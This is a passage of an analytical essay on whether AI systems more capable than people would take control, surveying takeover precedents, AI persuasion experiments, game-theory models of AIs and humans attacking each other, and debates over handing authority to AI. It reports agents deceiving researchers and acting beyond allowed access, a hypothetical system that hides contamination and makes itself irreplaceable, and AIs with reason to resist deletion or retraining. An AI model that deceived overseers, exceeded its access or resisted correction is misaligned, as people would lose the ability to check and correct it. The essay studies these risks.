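Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested whether a leader can be too clever for the group. They started from a model that Simonton had published in 1985. In the model, people accept a leader who is cleverer than they are, as long as they can still follow what he says, which they can do if he is no more than about one standard deviation above them. People who are cleverer than the leader criticise him. If he is z standard deviations above the group's average, his support is the share of people who can follow him minus the share who can outdo him:

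S(z) = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Support is highest at z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, roughly 18 IQ points above the group's average. Beyond that point, the leader loses more followers who can't understand him than he gains by silencing critics.

Antonakis and colleagues studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. The managers were rated by 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and bosses, and 171 of the managers also took a 12-minute intelligence test. The researchers predicted that ratings of good leadership would peak at an IQ of about 124, and found the peak at about 120. At an IQ of 106, an extra standard deviation of intelligence went with ratings about 0.55 standard deviations higher. By an IQ of about 128, higher intelligence went with lower ratings. The effect was real but modest, since allowing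 for this curve explained an extra 3.4% of the variation in ratings on average, compared with 0.5% for a straight line.

This gives LeCun some support, but it measures how leaders looked to the people around them, not what they achieved, a difference Antonakis and colleagues also stress. Historians' ratings of US presidents' performance correlate strongly, at 0.55, with estimates of the presidents' intelligence.

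The peak may also not apply to AI, because Simonton's model assumes that leaders don't simplify what they say, and a chatbot can explain the same idea to a professor or to a ten-year-old. If everyone less clever than the leader can follow him, the formula becomes 2Φ(z) − 1, which keeps rising with z but flattens out. In that version of the model, greater intelligence never reduces a leader's support, but it adds almost nothing once he is three standard deviations above the group.

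### Small forces and large empires

Small groups with few resources have gained enormous power several times in history. Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in just over two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor and ruled through him. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

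Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argues that the invaders' technology was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo attributes the rest of the invaders' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI with few resources and a moderate advantage could take over in favourable circumstances. For example, AI advisers might help one group of humans defeat another, then become the real rulers themselves.

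A reader objected that disease was the main cause of the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived, and it devastated the Aztec army. The reader compared this with Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases and Europeans conquered little until the late 19th century. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

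Historians' second objection is that the conquering force wasn't small. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press, that the conquest of Mexico would have been impossible without native allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They provided food, shelter, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of experienced warriors. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, so the Spanish made up about 1% of the army at most.

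Afonso succeeded without the help of plague, but he took ports, not empires. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans won control of the sea largely by default, because the region's rulers cared mainly about land and little about naval war and trade. Sharman's article *Myths of military revolution* adds that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, especially, by deferring to powerful states. A small advantage was not enough against strong local rulers who paid attention.

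The historians explain the conquests better, but Kokotajlo's warning is no less worrying, because a newcomer with almost no resources of its own can use other people's. The Tlaxcaltecs let the Spanish in because they expected to gain from it. Carballo says they misjudged the terms. They were used to empires that collected taxes and otherwise left local rulers alone, whereas Spain wanted to govern directly.

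The conquests are weak evidence about intelligence itself, because neither Kokotajlo nor his critics suggest that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. The Spaniards' advantages were steel, horses, ships, experience and immunity, and an AI system would have to get most of these from people.

### Persuasion

If an AI has to get its resources from people, its power depends a lot on how well it can persuade them. Barak and Edelman were sceptical that it could do this well, since even an adult struggles to talk a child into giving up a toy. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

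Experiments since then have found AI to be very persuasive in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with an AI model moved people's political opinions 41% to 52% more than reading an AI-written message. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI changed their minds more than every group of humans did:

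| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice and three hours of practice | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |

The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. This reduced the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, on a slightly different calculation. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying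 more information, not by arguing more cleverly. The claims didn't have to be true, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people, found that a conversation with AI raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. Changes in people's attitudes did not predict changes in their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also let participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

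These results undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's broader suggestion that human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible, but not their prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test involving a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity willingly. Persuading someone to give up a few pence is also very different from persuading an engineer to hand over a password and risk her job.

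Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically after ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a chatbot that had to find openings to persuade people in their own conversations. They built the chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of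 them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. Four in ten people in the first group never came across the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the estimated effect on those it did reach was still only 0.068, so lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. The chatbot typically spent about 54 words per conversation on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Its users also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

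Velez and colleagues estimate that an open conversation would shift the vote on a basic income proposal by 21 percentage points among the people who took part. If one voter in a hundred agreed to such a conversation, the overall result would move by about a fifth of a point. Access to people therefore matters at least as much as skill for mass persuasion.

But an AI that wanted power might not need to persuade many people. It could concentrate on a few with authority, such as the engineers who set its permissions, and might already talk to them all day. None of these experiments tested this kind of targeted persuasion.

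### Breaking in and being let in

Hacking can give an AI system, or the people using it, access that nobody agreed to give them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had grown about eightfold, and investigators think many of the attacks involved AI.

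The rise is good evidence that capability can help attackers gain access, but weaker evidence that AI defeats well-run defences. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree, since they favour protecting the targets over relying on the AI's good behaviour. But many organisations evidently don't follow good practice, which leaves them vulnerable. People also directed these attacks, so any power gained went to them and not to the AI.

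AI systems have sometimes misused access that people gave them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could do this quickly because it controlled the connection and the tests could continue without it. Cutting off AI agents would be much more expensive for a bank that had rebuilt its daily work around them, and the bank might well decide to wait.

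## The view that the AI's goals decide, whatever the gap

People who think an AI's goals determine whether it is safe argue that a more capable system is a threat only if its goals conflict with human interests. Similarly, a surgeon has almost complete power over a patient under anaesthetic, but the patient is safe because the surgeon wants him to recover. A burglar can be dangerous even if he is no stronger or cleverer than the householder.

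Hinton accepts a version of this view. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports his remark that more intelligence might make people safer if AI's main concern were our well-being, but that at present its main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give it. Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence therefore makes a system less likely to misunderstand its goal, but doesn't make it care about people's well-being.

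Much more pessimistic writers also think that goals matter. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction if developers build one with anything like today's methods. They disagree with optimists largely about whether anyone can get the goals right in time.

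### Four combinations of gap and goals

Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply better than the city's engineers could. It may be slightly or much better, and its goals may match or conflict with the residents' goals.

| | Shared goals | Conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gap** | People are in control and mostly safe | Control is contested and people are at risk |
| **Large gap** | The AI is in control in practice; people are safe while it keeps its goals | The AI is in control and people are in grave danger |

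If the gap is small and the system shares human goals, the engineers can follow its reasoning and overrule its mistakes. The system doesn't intend to harm residents, but they could still suffer from an accident, or from a mayor who orders it to cut off a district that voted against him.

Suppose the gap is small, but training rewarded the system for low costs and few complaints, so it under-reports contamination. An engineer may notice that the hospitals are filling up and switch the system off, but that could take weeks, and people would fall ill in the meantime. Whether the engineers can regain control depends on resources and access, such as whether they can still work the valves by hand.

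If the gap is large and the goals are shared, the water is cleaner than ever, but no engineer can tell why the system closes one main and opens another. The council has the legal right to dismiss the system but doesn't dare. If the gap is large and the goals conflict, the system may hide the contamination so well that no one can find it, or make itself impossible to replace before anyone looks.

In these four cases, safety depends mainly on the AI's goals and control mainly on the size of the gap, so the view that goals decide explains whether people are safe much better than whether they are in charge. An important exception is that a highly capable system might share the goal of keeping people in charge, and so explain itself and obey orders it could easily ignore. People would then direct it, but only for as long as it kept that goal.

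Goals can also overlap only in part, as when a farmer wants his sheep well fed and safe from wolves until he sends them to slaughter. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose a "Shepherd Test" of whether an AI treats weaker agents as people treat animals. It scores the AI from 0 to 1 on how far it controls the weaker agents, uses them for its own ends, puts its own survival first, and cares for them when it gains nothing by it. A system passes if its first three scores are well above one half and its care score is in a middle range. In one proposed trial, a household robot is rewarded only for how well the home runs, and must decide whether to help a broken toy robot or leave it broken.

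The proposed test is odd because an AI has to exploit others to pass it. Bouneffouf and colleagues also expect an AI that passes to avoid "domesticating" humans, which is hard to reconcile with those scores. But they are right that care and exploitation can coexist in a relationship, so signs that an AI cares about people wouldn't be enough to show that it is safe.

### The baby and its mother

Hinton says that less intelligent beings generally don't control more intelligent ones, but he gives a baby and its mother as an exception. A baby can't argue with its mother, threaten her or pay her, but she gets up at night when it cries because she finds the crying hard to bear and wants the baby to thrive. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care about people once it was more intelligent and powerful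 than they were. He expected such systems to want to keep the instinct, much as a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her child. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct technically.

One objection is that the baby did nothing to make its mother care. Evolution did that, long before the baby was born. In the standard account, a gene for helping relatives spreads when

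r × B > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper, both counted in surviving offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child r is one half, so care pays, in evolutionary terms, when the child gains more than twice what the mother loses. People and AI systems share no genes, so nothing similar would make an AI care about us. Training favours whatever earns reward, and the market favours whatever customers buy.

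Hinton could reply that this is why developers must build the care in. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and adoptive parents love children who share none of their genes. The objection does not refute his proposal, but it makes the example much less reassuring. A mother and baby show that a stronger party can care about a weaker one, but not that the weaker party can bring this about. People would have to produce in AI the care that evolution produced in mothers, and they might do it badly. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own weight because the chick's calls trigger the warbler's feeding response. An AI trained to care about people might similarly come to care about something that only resembles their well-being, such as their approval.

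Even when a mother's care works perfectly, her baby isn't in control in any strong sense. It gets its milk, but it can't decide to play with the scissors. Hinton doesn't seem to expect more than this for us. Ma reports Hinton's view that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people out of the way only when its mission required it. But if it were so much smarter than us, "a lot of the time it just will take ...", because that would be the way to get things done.

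### Why the gap still matters

If safety depends on an AI's goals, people need to know what those goals are, and this gets harder as the gap grows. Suppose developers think that nine in ten systems of a certain kind have good goals. They test one. A system with good goals always passes, and one with bad goals passes with probability s. After a pass, the probability that the system has good goals is

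0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × s).

If a bad system passes the test one time in ten, a pass raises the developers' confidence from 90% to about 99%. If a bad system is clever enough to recognise every test and behave well until it ends, then s, the chance that a bad system passes, is 1, and their confidence stays at 90%. Experiments on whether weaker overseers can check stronger systems could help show how quickly s rises with capability.

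Mistakes also become more expensive. University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* uses the story of King Midas, who didn't really want his breakfast to turn to gold, to argue that the more powerful AI becomes, the more people will ask of it and the more carefully they must specify its goals. One can combine both effects in a single formula. Let p be the probability that a system's goals are bad, d the probability that people find out in time, and H the harm if they don't. The expected harm is

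p × (1 − d) × H.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of bad goals, p, is 10% whatever the gap. With a small gap, people catch nine bad systems in ten, and each one they miss does £1 million of damage, so the expected harm is £10,000. With a large gap, they catch only two in ten, and each one they miss does £1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is £80 million, 8,000 times as much. To bring it back to £10,000 through better training alone, developers would have to cut p from one in ten to one in 80,000.

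AI systems have already hidden their behaviour from the people testing them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ma reports Hinton as saying that the agents' task was to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked together to deceive human researchers about what they had done. In September, OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of them after it had added more safeguards. People detected these cases, but any successful concealment would be missing from the record.

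This doesn't make the gap decisive by itself, because d wouldn't have to fall if methods for reading a system's goals improved as fast as its capabilities. But it does follow that "only the goals matter" is poor advice for anyone who can't yet tell what the goals are.

### Would a kind master be good enough?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that superintelligence would be a disaster even if developers got its goals right and could prove it, because it would make people the slaves of machines.

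He relies on Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, roughly meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests into account. A slave with a kind master who never gives him an order is therefore still unfree. He can go to market only because his master happens to allow it, and he would be wise to keep his master in a good mood. Many people think of freedom as the absence of interference, and by that definition the slave would be free, since nobody stops him doing what he wants.

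Sparrow argues that a superintelligence would dominate us because it could interfere in human choices whenever it liked, and its good intentions wouldn't remove that ability. In his words, "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He concludes that if there is a real risk of creating a superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

Taken strictly, the argument may apply too widely. Any ten of your neighbours could overpower you, but it would be strange to call you their slave. Pettit would presumably answer that the police and the courts would punish such an attack, so your neighbours can't interfere as they please. The argument then depends on whether anything could hold a superintelligence to account in the same way, which matters most if it exercises public authority.

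Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, disagrees with Sparrow about freedom. In *Super-AI*, he imagines an agent that gives people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. He argues that if living under such an agent were bad, it wouldn't be because people had less freedom. But his defence covers only "the right kind of agent", and people would still have to establish that they had built one.

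A blunter reply is that safety and welfare matter more than freedom from domination. Parents whose child has leukaemia would probably accept heavy dependence on a machine that could cure her. An employee of a leading AI company told the writer Ruxandra Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) says this attitude is common in San Francisco.

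The reply is persuasive if those are the only two options, but Sparrow recommends a third, which is not to build the superintelligence. Even someone who cares only about welfare should worry about being unable to undo the decision to build it. If there were a 0.5% chance each year that the AI's goodwill would fail, the chance of it lasting a century would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. People might survive such a failure if they could remove the AI, but otherwise their safety would depend on the failure never happening.

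### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 this became a public argument between the heads of AI companies. Critics had begun using "handoverism" for the idea that humanity should entrust its future to AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a version of it. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubted that anyone could be sure of its benevolence, and asked what part most people's consent would play. In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, spoke of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would take over as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people in the industry share the intuition that this is inevitable,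 not that it is good.

The dispute began on November 25. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Mills writes that they consider refusing irrational or even unethical if AI could demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than anyone. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

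Mills also reviewed Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also thought limits might be needed on how autonomously AI builds its successors. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and said that even if a central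 authority made decisions more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. This is close to Sparrow's point about kind masters, although Amodei doesn't conclude that the research should stop.

His rivals had already taken similar positions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a terrible idea. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes his remark that curing cancer in exchange for "all agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

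All three men say they oppose letting AI govern. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks Amodei's writing and the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders suggest otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with what Amodei has always said in public.

Amodei's distinction between governance and tasks is sensible, but it may not hold for long. A country could let AI decide who gets a hospital bed, who gets a loan and which families social workers visit, treating each as a task, and find that it had handed over much of its government without voting to. A better test might be whether people could take back the decisions they had given to AI. Passengers in self-driving cars can return to driving, for example, but that right is worth little if too few people have learned to drive.

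OpenAI followed on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Limiting the gap itself makes sense if a larger gap makes bad goals harder to detect.

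OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. The measure is simple, but it doesn't capture a model's goals or how easily people can monitor it. Altman and Brockman also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to those that didn't.

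Mowshowitz thinks the companies reject handover without having a better plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. Boaz Barak, who has doubts about AI's advantage in long-term strategy, would instead use AI to monitor AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. It would also leave people relying on well-behaved systems more capable than themselves to stay loyal.

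## The view that law and trade can keep the peace between unequal parties

Most people live safely among strangers who feel no loyalty to them and don't share their goals. A retired teacher may be less productive than nearly everyone in her town, but she can live on her savings because the surgeons and builders around her obey the same laws she does. The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should aim for a similar relationship with AI.

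Hanson thinks we should judge robots, by which he means advanced AI in general, as we would judge the people of a country we had to move to. Someone who had to leave her own country would want neighbours who valued her skills, sold her useful things cheaply and didn't rob her. She wouldn't choose a country because its people were stupid and sickly, and she probably wouldn't check how they answered surveys about their values. While robots are about as capable as people, we should want them to be law-abiding and as able as possible, because able partners have more to offer. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have little to sell and, like retirees choosing where to live, will mainly need the robots to respect their property. If the robots settle disputes with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people to live safely and comfortably on their "retirement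 income" in a very rich world, though they would no longer be central to it and would have much less control.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson compares this future with the arrival of cars, when most horses could no longer earn their keep. Unlike horses, people have savings, and Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. If a family has $50,000 invested and earns 10% a year after inflation, it can spend $5,000 a year for ever. Secure property rights alone don't support a family with no savings, and *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* asks how such people would survive if AI outcompeted their labour.

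One reader objected that developers who can make robots obey the law can presumably give them other good values too, but obedience to the law is easier to check. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that it is hard to find out whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, and practically impossible to find out whether its policy on toilet breaks is the best one by everybody's values. People therefore control companies mainly through rules, and Grace expects them to need rules even more for AI systems that they can't predict. Law also doesn't depend entirely on good character, since a thief may obey it for fear of the police. With very powerful AIs, though, the police would have to be other AIs, and they would need a reason to side with people.

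### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Grace at first doubted that law could protect people from much more powerful AIs. It seemed to Grace that an AI would take a person's property whenever the property was worth more than the cost of seizing it plus anything the person might produce with it. Grace came to think that this reasoning wrongly treats the world as one AI facing one person. If there are many AIs, each has property that a coalition of the others could take, and law protects them all because each expects most of the others to side with the victim.

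Such a law could survive even if the AIs did not care about people. To rob people safely, an AI would need a majority, measured by power, to change sides at the same moment. It would have to recruit that majority secretly, and anyone it approached could report it. A successful robbery would also set a precedent for majorities to rob minorities, and many of the AIs could expect to be in the next minority.

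A simple calculation shows when this fear would be enough. Let g be the proportion by which robbing people would increase an AI's wealth, q the resulting rise in the chance that others later rob the AI, and L the share of its wealth it would then lose. Leaving aside any gains from trade with people, robbery pays only if

g > q × L.

Suppose AIs own 99% of the world's wealth, and that if they seized the remaining 1%, they would divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each would become about 1% richer. If a breakdown of the law would cost each AI half its wealth, raising the risk of a breakdown by 2 percentage points would cancel the gain. But if people owned 30%, seizing it would make each AI 43% richer, and the risk would have to rise by about 86 percentage points to cancel the gain. On this reasoning, human property is safest when it is a tiny share of the total. AIs would have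 the most to gain from seizing it early on, when people still own almost everything, though the AIs would also be weaker then.

The argument depends heavily on the precedent that robbing people would set, which might be weak. The line between humans and machines is so obvious that AIs could treat the robbery as a special case and go on trusting each other. Grace recognises this danger and recommends a wide range of AI systems and human-machine mixtures, so that there is no clean line. She also warns against separate laws for humans and machines. Hanson similarly recommends that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions.

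Power also has to be spread widely among the AIs. An AI stronger than everyone else combined wouldn't need the law, and three very powerful AIs could conspire more easily than three million. Grace's argument therefore requires some balance of power among the AIs, but not between AIs and people. The philosophers David Hume and H. L. A. Hart, by contrast, thought rough equality mattered for everyone the law was meant to protect.

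### Why each side might attack first

The most detailed case for law is Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026). They consider AI systems that have some goals people don't want, can anticipate what others will do, and are powerful enough that they might win a fight.

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that developed it. If the system shares 40% of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the company has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. A system that understood this would have good reason to prevent it. The company gets most of the benefit of switching the system off, but everyone else shares the risk, because the system might retaliate against anyone likely to help the company.

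Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which AIs and humans each decide once whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack aims to disempower the other side permanently. For humans, attacking includes switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking total control of them. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
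| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is therefore the AIs' dominant strategy, meaning it is their better choice whatever humans do. The same is true for humans, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other.

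Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it is uncertain. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker can seize a lot and that striking first is a great advantage. If a successful surprise attack destroyed so much that the attacker's payoff was only 2,500, each side would do better to leave a peaceful opponent alone. They accept that other games are possible, and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

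Threatening to punish the AIs wouldn't help, because they already expect humans to switch them off. A simple right not to be deleted wouldn't be reliable either. Suppose that under this right, AIs would get 1,500 for obeying humans, and humans would get 3,500 for putting them to work. The AIs would then prefer obeying to fighting, and humans would prefer using the AIs to ignoring them. But this works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, which requires a total of more than 4,000. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because everything it gives the AIs would otherwise go to humans.

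### From one battle to many trades

Salib and Goldstein argue that nobody could enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, since the losers of a war might have no court left in which to sue. They propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts instead.

Suppose a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, and they agree on a price of 3, which would leave each with 3. Without a court, the buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, so the seller won't deliver. If the seller can sue, the buyer does better by paying. In the same way, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals.

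The right to make contracts wouldn't be enough by itself. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could confiscate the computing time as soon as the AI earned it. The AI would also need rights under tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. Otherwise, a customer could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for nothing. Companies already have all three kinds of rights, even though they aren't human and often want things that the public doesn't.

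In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade brings each side 3 points. A successful attack brings the attacker 5,000 but ends the trading. If neither side attacks, they can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has 5,001 points, more than it could have got by attacking.

This calculation makes peace look easier than it is, because it assumes that an attacker ends up with only 5,000 and loses everything it earned before. A real attacker could presumably keep its earnings, so only future trades would give it a reason to hold back. For peace to last, each side would always have to expect at least 1,667 more trades.

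Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less. They say that including it would generally mean only that peace needs more trades. But suppose each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before, perhaps because something might end the relationship. All future trades together are then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, even an endless series of trades isn't enough. Before attack becomes more attractive, the value of a trade can fall by about 20% a year if the parties trade daily, but by only 0.06% a year if they trade annually. The argument is therefore much stronger for an economy with billions of deals than for an AI that occasionally sells people a vaccine.

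Trust is a further problem, because each side should still attack if it is sure the other will. Suppose future trade is worth V to an AI, and the AI thinks humans will attack with probability p. It does better by trading if

(1 − p) × V > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 5,000.

If V is 5,001, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a human attack is enough to make attacking the better choice for the AI, but if V is 10,000, the AI should keep trading unless it thinks the chance is above 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, while AIs are still too weak to demand them. Giving up something they could easily have kept should make people's peaceful intentions more convincing.

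Proponents of this view cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence of trade's effect, because peaceful cities might attract more trade. But neither case involves a party that could soon do all the other's work more cheaply.

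### Low, moderate and high power

Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three groups by power, and don't claim that law would work against all of them. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs, because they can switch it off. Giving such a system rights makes little difference to the danger it poses. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity with little loss to itself and has no use for people, so it has no reason to respect a contract with them. Salib and Goldstein write that we are "dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are this powerful.

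A moderate-power system is roughly as capable as people, give or take a wide margin. It might win a war, but it might also lose, or destroy much of what it wanted to capture. Law matters most for such a system because it has a real choice between fighting and trading, and rights can make trading the better option. As in the bargaining model of war, the losses from fighting leave room for a deal that both sides prefer.

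The size of the gap therefore matters a lot even on this view, and the gap might not stay moderate. A system with rights could earn money, buy more chips and become a high-power system. The rights would then have delayed the war until people could not win it. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, and might make them report how they use their computing power. Fines could deter an AI once it had money to lose. But fines require someone to notice that an AI has broken the rules, and a system as clever as its inspectors might be good at hiding it.

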